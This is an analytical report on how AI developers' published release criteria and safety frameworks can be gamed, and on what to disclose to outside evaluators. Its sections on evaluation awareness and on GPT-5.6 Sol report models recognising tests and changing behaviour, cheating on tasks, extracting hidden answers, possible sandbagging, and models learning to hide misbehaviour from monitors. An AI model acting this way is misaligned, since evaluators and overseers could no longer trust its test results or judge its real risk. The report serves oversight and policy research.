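Employees who see a breach need to be able to report it to someone other than the person responsible. Anthropic accepts anonymous and named reports of possible non-compliance with its policy. Staff can choose who receives a report, and the options include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If a complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.

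Anthropic commits to investigating each report promptly, documenting its findings and protecting the reporter from retaliation. The board gets quarterly updates that include unsubstantiated reports. If the company substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly notify the board and "may" notify the public.

In March 2026, Anthropic published an updated reporting policy that also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. This helps when a rule is ambiguous, because an employee who is unsure what a clause means may hesitate to accuse a colleague. AIWI, a group that works on whistleblowing at AI companies, pointed out that an earlier version was not a complete whistleblowing policy, since it covered only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy and left other misconduct to policies that Anthropic had not published.

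OpenAI's governance framework lists employee reports as one way to detect safety incidents, but describes no channel for reporting breaches that haven't led to one, such as a launch without a required test. California law requires an internal channel for some safety concerns, but staff would find it easier to use if the framework explained how that channel applies to the release rule.

Both companies also plan regular reviews. Anthropic conducts its own and commissions an outside one about once a year. The outside review focuses on procedure, so it could confirm that the right executives approved a risk report without establishing that the report's argument was sound. At least every 12 months, OpenAI assesses whether its governance framework is adequate. It commits to writing and carrying out a plan to fix the problem if it finds that it has not followed the EU Code. The annual audits that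 Illinois will require will probably use the same records.

### The cost in time and staff

Neither company's policy gives a figure for the cost of keeping these records or training staff. The costs OpenAI disclosed in August are for pauses and monitoring, which would be expensive even with little paperwork.

Apollo's work at OpenAI gives some idea of how much work it takes to check a safety argument. Six people will spend four months assessing the four claims about subversion, which is 24 person-months if all of them work full time. Other outside teams will examine other questions.

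Reading the finished record takes much less time. If 200 Anthropic employees each spent two hours on an unredacted risk report, the total would be 400 hours, or ten working weeks for one person. Two to four reports a year would still take less than one full-time job. Evaluators probably have more work to do, because they have to run the tests as well as document them. Anthropic's experience with its three-month deadline suggests that too tight a schedule can make the tests worse.

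## How can published criteria be gamed?

A developer can game a published release rule by following and recording every step without making its model any safer. Most gaming depends on choices the rule leaves open, such as which test to run, how often to run it, and what counts as a new model. AI models are also a source of error, because many now recognise tests and behave differently during them.

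A developer that wants to launch a model has a reason to make it look less capable and better protected than it is. The developer benefits from low scores on tests of dangerous abilities, such as hacking, because they keep the model below the capability threshold, and from high scores on tests of safeguards, such as refusing harmful requests.

### Choosing an easy test

The choice of test can decide whether a model looks dangerous. GPT-5.3-Codex did well in OpenAI's simulated network attacks but failed every one of the more realistic simulations set by the security firm Irregular. OpenAI reported both results. If a rule didn't name the test, a developer could have reported only Irregular's result and concluded that the model was bad at hacking. A test can also be easy to pass because it measures the wrong thing, as critics said of xAI's old honesty limit.

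Public tests can lose their value even if nobody means to cheat. *The Automated Understudy*, from Notes from the Circus, gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after finding that every frontier model it checked could reproduce the official solution or details of the problem for some tasks. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, and frontier models' scores on that test rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro because about 30% of its tasks were faulty.

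These tests measured programming skill, not safety. Leaked questions could do more harm in a test of refusals, because a model trained on them might refuse every one and still answer the same request when it is reworded. Testers can limit the damage by keeping some questions secret.

The choice of test affects the result, and public tests become less informative over time. Both problems are well documented. A developer may also have picked a release test because its model would pass, but this is much harder to prove.

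### Testing with too little effort

Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that it had left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests. The company reported this itself, so it looks more like haste than gaming. But if a rule requires a test without specifying how much effort to put into elicitation, a developer could leave out such techniques on purpose.

A developer could also tell a model to do badly. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report raises the possibility that people could instruct a model to underperform on tests of dangerous abilities. Anthropic described this as a risk and did not say it had happened.

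### Repeating a test until the model passes

Suppose a rule allows at most 4 unsafe answers in 100, and a model's true rate is 8%. The model should fail, since it will give eight unsafe answers in an average test. But it will sometimes be lucky. If each answer is independent, the number of unsafe answers, X, follows a binomial distribution:

P(X ≤ 4) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.08ᵏ × 0.92¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to 4

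C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 100 answers are unsafe. The five terms are:

| Unsafe answers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.02% | 0.21% | 0.90% | 2.54% | 5.36% | 9.03% |

The model therefore has about a 9% chance of passing one test. If the developer runs ten independent tests and reports only the best, the model needs to pass just once:

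1 − (1 − 0.0903)¹⁰ ≈ 0.61

A developer can game a published criterion by repeating a test and reporting only a passing result. If a model has a 9% chance of passing on each independent attempt, the same model has a 61% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The reported result would be genuine, and would mislead readers only because the developer left out the failures.

Ten runs on the same 100 questions would not be fully independent, so luck would help less than the calculation suggests. The calculation better fits ten fresh sets of questions, or ten equally unsafe versions of a model. Choosing the best of ten versions can also be legitimate engineering, because some may be safer. The developer can check this by testing the chosen version again on new questions. If its true rate is still 8%, it has only a 9% chance of passing the second time.

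The remedy is to choose the model version, the test and the number of attempts before anyone sees a result, and then to report every attempt. A developer can still run ten tests if it adds the results together. With 1,000 questions in total and a limit of 40 unsafe answers, a model that truly gives unsafe answers 8% of the time would pass less than once in 100,000 tries. Requiring a pass in each of the ten tests would be too harsh, because a model with a true rate of 2% would pass a single test about 95% of the time but all ten only about 59% of the time.

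The reasons to worry about repeated testing are mainly statistical. California's SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their risk assessments but does not expressly require them to disclose how many attempts or versions failed. A developer could therefore repeat tests until it gets a pass without outsiders noticing.

### Calling a new model a minor update

SB 53 leaves each developer to explain when a modified model needs a new transparency report, so a developer could avoid publishing one by describing a large change as small.

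When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in autumn 2026, it presented its argument about misalignment as a list of changes from the argument for earlier models. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the new model's greater abilities weakened the case for three of the eight main claims. Anthropic thought its conclusions still held because it had more evidence than it needed. Mowshowitz largely agreed, but worried that a developer could dismiss one small change after another until the original argument no longer held.

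Small increases in risk can add up over successive releases. If each release carried 10% more risk than the one before, no single release would look alarming, but ten of them would multiply the risk by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. A developer can guard against this by comparing each new model with both its immediate predecessor and the last model that received a full assessment.

### Moving the threshold

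Changes to thresholds are well documented because developers publish them. Williams and Freund describe one that Anthropic made in February 2026 in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the old policy, the next threshold for AI research was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to produce an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy dropped that threshold and kept a higher one, the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic no longer commits to producing the affirmative case, although it recommends that the whole industry make a similar argument.

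Anthropic raised the threshold in the same month that it reported difficulty placing Claude Opus 4.6 below the old one. The timing looks suspicious but doesn't establish a motive, because developers often discover that a threshold is badly defined only when a model approaches it.

A threshold can also move without any change to the text if nobody knows exactly where it was. In Anthropic's biology trials of Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the participants' work without the model, compared with 8.4 days for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Of 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision, but asked what result would have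 changed it.

### The incentive not to declare a threshold reached

Under Anthropic's old policy, reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund explain that this gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached one, which could give a misleading picture of the risk. Anthropic cited this incentive as one reason for rewriting the policy.

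This incentive works even if no one lies. Suppose the evidence is evenly balanced on whether a model has reached a threshold. If the developer declares the threshold reached, it faces a certain and immediate setback, perhaps months of delay. If it doesn't, it faces consequences only if the model causes harm or outsiders prove the decision wrong. Since both conclusions are defensible, the developer is likely to choose the one that avoids the delay.

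Removing a burdensome duty weakens the incentive to game the criteria, but it also removes the protection the duty provided. Williams and Freund considered whether Anthropic should have kept its promise to pause and relied on an exception for cases where competitors had weaker safeguards. They thought this would have tempted the company to argue that its model added little risk even when that was untrue. On balance they preferred an open change of policy, though they expected a report that admits unacceptable risk to attract less scrutiny than a broken promise to pause.

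The Mythos 5.2 release shows that people can still disagree about whether a model has crossed a published threshold. Anthropic's threshold for AI research refers to a doubling in the rate of progress, and the company said it did not believe that internal use of the model had doubled its own rate. Mowshowitz disputed this. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 (Mowshowitz quotes a range of 1.62 to 2.28), though that estimate was for a later internal model.

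The day after the release, Anthropic updated the registration document for its share listing to say that it had met the threshold. Its policy covers expected as well as observed progress, and Anthropic based the finding on future models. Mowshowitz found it plausible that Anthropic had deliberately weakened Mythos 5.2 to stay below the limit, because the early version METR tested was better at AI research than the released one. This is speculation, and developers change models before release for many other reasons.

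A published rule could settle part of the dispute by stating how to treat an uncertain result. With a threshold of 2, an estimate of 1.9 with a range that extends to 2.28 falls short if the rule uses the best estimate, but counts as crossing if the developer must treat the threshold as crossed unless the evidence rules it out.

OpenAI took the more cautious approach with both GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra, so the incentive not to declare does not always prevail.

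### Keeping a model inside the company

Many duties begin only when a developer releases a model. They include SB 53's transparency report and the general requirement for safeguards at the High level in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). A developer can postpone such duties by using the model internally for longer.

Longer internal use can increase the risk. In an essay on the limits of testing before release, METR wrote that thieves could steal the weights, employees could misuse the model, and the model could interfere with research or try to copy itself elsewhere. A test just before release would come too late to prevent any of this. METR recommended that developers at least test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. Secrecy adds to the problem because the public cannot question the safeguards on a model it doesn't know exists.

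Commercial pressure usually pushes developers to release a model, because an unreleased model earns nothing from customers and a competitor may launch first. But as models become better at AI research, a developer can gain a great deal from using one internally, which reduces the pressure to release it. Anthropic already had a more capable internal model when it released Mythos 5.2. Any active developer will have a newer model in preparation, so this does not show that Anthropic was avoiding its duties.

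Voluntary policies close part of this gap, since OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's risk reports both cover some internal models. The legally binding documents are weaker. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin of Encode that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. OpenAI's equivalent document covers internal use only "in some cases".

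Starting the duties at internal deployment would remove the reason to delay a release, but staff would have to rush their assessments so that colleagues could start using the model. Reporting at fixed intervals, such as every three months, would put less pressure on any single decision, but a new model might run for weeks before the next report. So fixed intervals are reasonable only if the current safeguards would also be adequate for a somewhat more capable model.

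### Deliberate gaming and optimism under pressure

Deliberate gaming means knowingly using a misleading result. Optimism under pressure can also lead people to rely on misleading results, without any dishonesty. A team with a launch date may look harder for faults in an alarming test result than in a reassuring one, and each decision can seem reasonable to the people making it.

Outsiders will rarely be able to tell deliberate gaming from honest mistakes. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic's reasons for keeping Mythos 5.2 below the research threshold looked "motivated", but he also wrote that the company's judgements about thresholds usually lead to good decisions. Dated records would help an investigator check whether staff repeated only the tests that went badly, changed the pass level after seeing the scores, or made mistakes that consistently favoured a launch. Such a pattern would suggest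 bias but would not prove intent.

The difference matters for penalties, since SB 53 exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. It matters less for prevention, because setting the test and the pass level beforehand protects against both. A developer can do this without accusing its own staff of dishonesty.

### When a model recognises the test

A developer can choose its tests honestly and still get a misleading result if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Researchers call this ability to recognise tests "evaluation awareness". OpenAI has found that it increases with each generation of models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). A test environment that seemed realistic to one generation may be recognisable as a test to the next.

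In a study published on 3 November 2026, OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real programming work. In 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, the models mentioned in their reasoning that they were being tested, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

The models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The usual fear is the opposite, that models behave well only when someone is watching. The model's guess about the purpose of the test mattered most. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their input. The test cases matched real ones only approximately, and the study covered only six models.

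A developer can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that every model is a little worse than its score, because tests of Anthropic's models suggest that the error can go either way. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) studied Claude Fable 5.2, which is Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. In a task that offered an obvious way to cheat, the model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% after the researcher added a sentence telling it that the task was part of a benchmark. The same sentence barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

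If a release rule had set a limit of 10%, whether Fable 5.2 passed would have depended on one sentence. The experiment covered only one task, chosen because it seemed likely to show a difference, and peralice called the results very tentative.

Anthropic also looks for signs of evaluation awareness inside its models. It found that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this affect a substantive choice, in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed. Readers therefore cannot tell whether awareness made the model look safer or more dangerous. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Neo Research also found such awareness in two Chinese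 models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, would be more serious, because a model that had crossed a capability threshold could appear to be below it. Kumari writes that Anthropic's risk report raises the possibility that a misaligned model might sandbag to improve its chances of deployment or reduce its monitoring. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists sandbagging only as a research topic, so sandbagging has no High or Critical threshold of its own.

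### GPT-5.6 Sol: one model, three results

Models also cheat in tests of ability, and the result can depend on how that cheating is scored. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat, according to Notes from the Circus. A month earlier, METR (2026) had shown how much the scoring rule can change the result.

METR was trying to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. For example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer to one task. METR calculated the result in three ways:

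| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tests can measure reliably |

Suppose a release rule had set a limit of 40 hours, one working week. The model would have passed under METR's standard method but failed under either of the others. Each method is defensible. A model that steals an answer has not shown that it can do the task, but it has shown some skill at getting around controls. Leaving such attempts out avoids that argument but removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

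METR counted cheating as failure because that was its usual practice, so it did not choose the method to suit the result. A developer with no fixed practice could calculate all three numbers and publish only the lowest. To prevent this, a release rule would have to specify how testers score cheating and require them to report how much the result depends on the scoring method.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores supplied by OpenAI. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

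METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. If future models appeared to misbehave much less, METR might become more concerned, since the models could have learned to avoid detection. A release criterion that only limits the number of detected incidents could therefore reward a model for hiding its misbehaviour.

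### Would a shared perplexity limit be harder to game?

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes common capability limits and suggests that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote the post, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

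The main measure would be perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next piece of a text better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the technical case eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He reports that the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next piece a probability of 37% (e⁻⁰·⁹⁹), and a model at 0.70 would give it 50%.

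A developer near such a limit would want a *higher* perplexity, to make its model look less capable. The table compares the proposal with the ways of gaming the criteria.

| Route | Would a perplexity limit close it? |
|---|---|
| Choosing an easy test | Only if all developers use the same text and the same scoring |
| Testing with little effort | Partly: the score doesn't depend on clever prompting, but it misses abilities added by later training |
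| Repeating the test | Largely: luck matters little if the text is long enough |
| Calling a model a minor update | No: further training for particular skills may barely change the score |
| Moving the threshold | No: the limits are meant to evolve |
| Not declaring a threshold reached | Partly: a number is harder to dispute, if outsiders can check it |
| Keeping the model internal | Largely: the limit applies to development, whether or not a release follows |
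| A model recognising the test | Perhaps: predicting ordinary text gives fewer signs of a staged situation |

The proposal is strongest on internal use, because a developer could not avoid the limit by postponing a release. Its biggest weakness is that perplexity misses gains from later training, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If a limit had stood a little below GPT-4's score, OpenAI could have made most of the progress between those models without reaching it. A real limit would give a developer a strong reason to focus on improvements that perplexity doesn't measure.

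A model's perplexity score also depends on how its developer chooses to divide text into tokens, the pieces that the model reads. Suppose a model's total uncertainty about a passage is 100 bits. If the developer divides the passage into 50 tokens, the average is 2 bits per token. If it uses 40 longer tokens, the average is 2.5, so the same ability produces a higher perplexity. Measuring uncertainty per byte of text would solve this problem, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested it for comparisons between companies.

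Developers would also need to test their models on the same text. OpenAI used its own internal code because it relies on those numbers most. Microsoft, with OpenAI's permission, used the same data and divided the text the same way, and reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. Companies can therefore compare models directly when they cooperate, but OpenAI cannot give its private code to every competitor and regulator. An independent body could hold a separate text and run the test.

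OpenAI has not proposed a value or date for the first limit, as PYMNTS reports in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. It has suggested allowing developers past the first limit once they can monitor their models well enough, but has not defined a test for that. Even if perplexity were difficult to manipulate, a developer that reached the limit could choose an easy test of monitoring, or repeat one until its model passed.

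## What should stay unpublished, and who should see it?

Developers can publish most of a release rule, which decides what happens when a model fails a test, because very little of it would help an attacker or a competitor. They have better reasons to withhold test questions, details that would help someone get around a safeguard, and some commercial information. People outside the company still need to read that material, because a developer could otherwise use secrecy to hide a weak test or an unwelcome result.

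### What to publish and what to withhold

| Material | Reason to publish | Reason to withhold | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and decision rights | Outsiders can check a launch against the rule and know who answers for it | Weak: competitors could copy the procedure, which would usually be a good thing | Everyone |
| Pass levels | Readers can tell whether a score was good enough | Staff may aim for the number and neglect whatever it doesn't measure | Everyone |
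| Exact test questions | Researchers can check whether the questions measure the danger | Models may train on them, and some questions could teach a reader something dangerous | Outside evaluators; the public gets a description and harmless samples |
| Safeguard details | Researchers can look for weaknesses | Attackers can look for them too | Outside evaluators; the public learns what kind of safeguard it is and how well it held |
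| Trade secrets | Training methods and computing power help explain a model's risks | Competitors could copy them | Evaluators and regulators, in confidence |
| Partners' identities | Readers can judge whether evaluators are independent | Contracts may forbid it, and thieves could target a named customer | Everyone for evaluators; evaluators and regulators for sensitive customers |

Hiding a pass level does little to prevent gaming, because the developer's own staff know the level and can aim for it anyway. Secrecy would mainly stop readers from noticing that a model had only just passed.

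xAI's 2025 framework combined a public limit with private questions. A developer that does this can still tell readers how many questions there are, who wrote them and how it scores the answers. It can also publish a hash of the test before using it. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one letter of the file produces a different code. An auditor who later receives the questions can compute the code again and confirm that nobody swapped hard questions for easy ones after seeing the results.

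A general description of a safeguard can be harmless or even useful. In October 2024 Anthropic published its plans for protecting model weights, which included planting fake weights to catch intruders. Thieves who know that some weights are fake have a reason to hesitate, but they could avoid the trap if they knew which ones. Anthropic kept the description general to avoid weakening its defences.

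Test results need similar treatment. For the invented model discussed earlier, readers should learn about the 30-hour jailbreak and its fix but don't need the prompts the testers used.

In the April version of its policy, Anthropic listed the names of organisations it works with as an example of what it may redact from risk reports. This makes sense for a customer with access to a less restricted model, because a thief could use the name to work out whose account to steal. It makes less sense for an evaluator, because readers can't judge whether an evaluator is independent without knowing who it is.

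### When does secrecy make a test work better?

The economist Edward Lazear studied this problem in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006). Police cannot watch every road and an exam cannot cover a whole subject, so police and teachers must decide whether to announce which roads or topics they will check. An announcement gives people a strong incentive to behave well or study hard, but only on those roads or topics. Secrecy spreads the incentive across all of them but makes it weaker on each.

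Suppose a model poses risks in ten areas and an inspector has time to test two. The developer pays a penalty of 100 for each test it fails, and it always fails in an area without a safeguard. If the inspector picks two areas at random and keeps the choice secret, each area has a 2-in-10 chance of being tested, so leaving an area unprotected carries an expected penalty of 0.2 × 100 = 20. If the inspector announces the choice, the penalty for leaving an area unprotected is 100 in the two chosen areas and zero in the other eight.

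A developer that only wants to save money will add a safeguard wherever it costs less than the expected penalty:

| Cost of a safeguard, per area | Areas protected if tests are unannounced | Areas protected if tests are announced |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 | 2 |
| 25 | 0 | 2 |

Secrecy works well when safeguards are cheap compared with the expected penalty, but it can fail completely when they are not. Lazear similarly concluded that keeping an exam's content secret works better for students who learn easily, while announcing it works better for those who find learning hard.

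An inspector can also make all ten areas worth protecting when safeguards cost 25. Testing three areas instead of two would raise the expected penalty to 30, and doubling the penalty would raise it to 40.

Partial disclosure can protect more areas than full secrecy or full announcement. Suppose safeguards cost 15 in each of five areas and 25 in each of the other five. Under full secrecy, the developer protects the five cheap areas, and under full announcement, it protects two. But the inspector could announce that one test will fall among the five cheap areas and the other among three named expensive ones. The expected penalty would then be 20 in each cheap area (100 ÷ 5) and about 33 in each of the three expensive ones (100 ÷ 3). Each penalty exceeds the cost of the safeguard, so the developer would protect all eight areas.

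The calculation assumes that a developer cares only about penalties. A developer that also wants to avoid causing harm will protect more areas than the calculation predicts.

### Bank stress tests

Bank regulators have argued about secret tests for years. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, runs an annual stress test that estimates how much large banks would lose in a severe recession. The result helps determine how much capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses) each bank must hold. The Fed publishes the imagined recession but has traditionally withheld many details of the models it uses to calculate the losses.

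The economists Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams analysed this policy in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*. If a regulator reveals its model, banks can game the test by choosing assets whose risks the model underestimates. If it keeps the model secret, a cautious bank may avoid investments that would benefit society for fear of failing the test. The regulator can reduce that fear by making it easier to pass. Leitner and Williams found that some disclosure may still be best, for example when a shortage of capital would do little damage.

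In a 2019 policy statement, the Fed gave similar reasons for holding back some detail. Full disclosure could let banks improve their results without reducing their risks. It might also lead them to copy the Fed's models instead of building their own, and they could then all miss the same dangers.

The Fed has since moved towards disclosure. In December 2024 banking groups sued it, arguing that it was setting capital requirements with models the public had never had a proper chance to comment on. In October 2025 the Fed proposed publishing detailed documentation of its models and inviting comment on major changes before using them. Supporters expected disclosure to help banks plan better and outside experts find errors. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, opposed the proposal because he thought it would weaken the stress test and make it slower to adapt to new risks.

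Like the cautious bank, a developer facing a secret test of refusals might train its model to refuse harmless biology questions in case one resembles a test question. To discourage this, the inspector would have to include harmless questions in the test and mark down needless refusals.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The Fed designs the test, runs it and sets the consequences. Under most release rules, an AI developer does all three for its own model. Hiding the test from the public doesn't create the uncertainty Lazear's argument depends on, because the developer already knows what is in the test. The developer can hide the questions from the engineers who train the model, which makes it harder to train for the test. But the engineers and the testers still answer to the same executives, who want to launch the model.

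The penalties also differ. A bank that does badly has to hold more capital, while a developer that fails its own test only delays its launch. The developer's executives can often decide that the remaining risk is acceptable. California's fine for breaking a published framework may be far less than the cost of a delay. In the example, safeguards would then cost more than the expected penalty, so keeping the tests secret would protect nothing.

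Unlike a mortgage in a stress test, an AI model might behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. The tester therefore has to make the test look realistic to the model as well as keep it secret from the developer.

An outside tester could make the tests harder for the developer to predict by keeping its own questions private and choosing which areas to test after the developer has finished its safeguards. The tester would need enough time before the launch, which the UK AI Security Institute did not have with Astra.

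### Anthropic's rules on redaction and outside review

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes who may read the parts of a risk report that the company doesn't publish. Version 3.4 allows the company to redact text to comply with the law, protect intellectual property, keep the public safe or protect someone's privacy. This list of grounds is open-ended, unlike the one in California's SB 53. Since July, Anthropic has committed to disclosing every redaction in the public version. It aims to give a brief reason for each but warns that many reasons will be very general.

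Anthropic now guarantees fully unredacted reports to only some employees. It explained that some information may be both "material to our risk assessment" and too sensitive to share with all staff who have regular clearance. It therefore expects that some redactions could hide important facts from most of its employees.

The policy requires an outside review when a report is "significantly redacted" and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic calls a report significantly redacted when someone reading only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. The policy also requires a review when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, a power the Trust gained on 29 April.

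These triggers leave a gap. If a model gave dangerous help with biological weapons but remained below the threshold for AI research, Anthropic could black out most of the biology chapter without triggering an automatic review, although the Trust could still request one. Anthropic has since declared the research threshold met based on future models, so the automatic review may apply once a risk report covers one of them.

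The Trust must approve the choice of reviewer, and the reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers see everything except what the company must withhold to obey the law or keep its legal rights. They publish their opinion of the report's reasoning and of the redactions, including whether any redacted passage is relevant to a point on which they disagree with Anthropic. Since July, the company has been allowed to divide a report among several reviewers, so possibly no single outsider will read all of it.

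An outside review is also likely to come too late to stop a decision. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board and the Trust, after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. It asks for comments within 30 days. Anthropic wants reviewers to finish before the board and the Trust consider the report, but does not yet require this.

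METR has carried out several such reviews. In a pilot, METR (2025) received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, it read the full text and assessed the redactions against four criteria, including their scope and stated justification. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on answers to more than two dozen questions and on a version of Anthropic's February report that included five passages the public could not read. Readers can't tell from the number of missing passages whether they matter, so the reviewer's opinion of them is more useful.

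### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with employee-level access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that, in difficult negotiations, both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The information a company wants to protect as a trade secret can also be important evidence about risk.

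Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started work. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes a pilot with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic, as reported by Reuters and in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), with the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and later accounts of that agreement.

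| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Material OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
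| Conversations with staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Mainly with staff OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Comment on redactions | METR may say publicly whether they were justified | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

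METR's terms are close to what Anthropic promised. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds its model architecture because evaluators may also work for competitors, but will generally try to share these details when the stakes justify it. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, has less freedom to publish than METR because it needs the company's approval.

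OpenAI's pilot is narrower. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Apollo may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee mentions that the company skipped a required test, Apollo may have to find other evidence before reporting it. Apollo can still tell readers that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

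None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that there are no established standards for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also objects that OpenAI approves the members of many of the teams. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but its criticism matches that of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. The researchers regard the pilot as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

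These projects will reveal little about whether OpenAI follows its release rule. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four assessments checks whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. A second Transluce project, planned for early 2027, comes closest because it would include information on how test results affect release decisions. Transluce cannot publish results from its first project about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

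Outside reviewers also need enough people and time to use their access. After the Hugging Face break-in, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They warned that the agents' judgement was significantly worse than human researchers'. Anthropic, which gives independent researchers employee-level access, compares its arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies that banks get whole teams of examiners, and that six people cannot audit a frontier developer.

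OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, according to principles it issued in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The request is reasonable because attackers can use an unrepaired flaw, but a company could also use the time to delay an embarrassing report. Software security researchers often deal with this by setting a fixed deadline, commonly 90 days, after which they publish whether or not the flaw is fixed.

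### Sharing information before and during training

Evaluators who get access just before a launch cannot prevent an accident during training, so some proposals would give outsiders access earlier. In October, METR proposed a broad assessment of misalignment in unreleased models. Evaluators would ideally have the same access to code, including training code, and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

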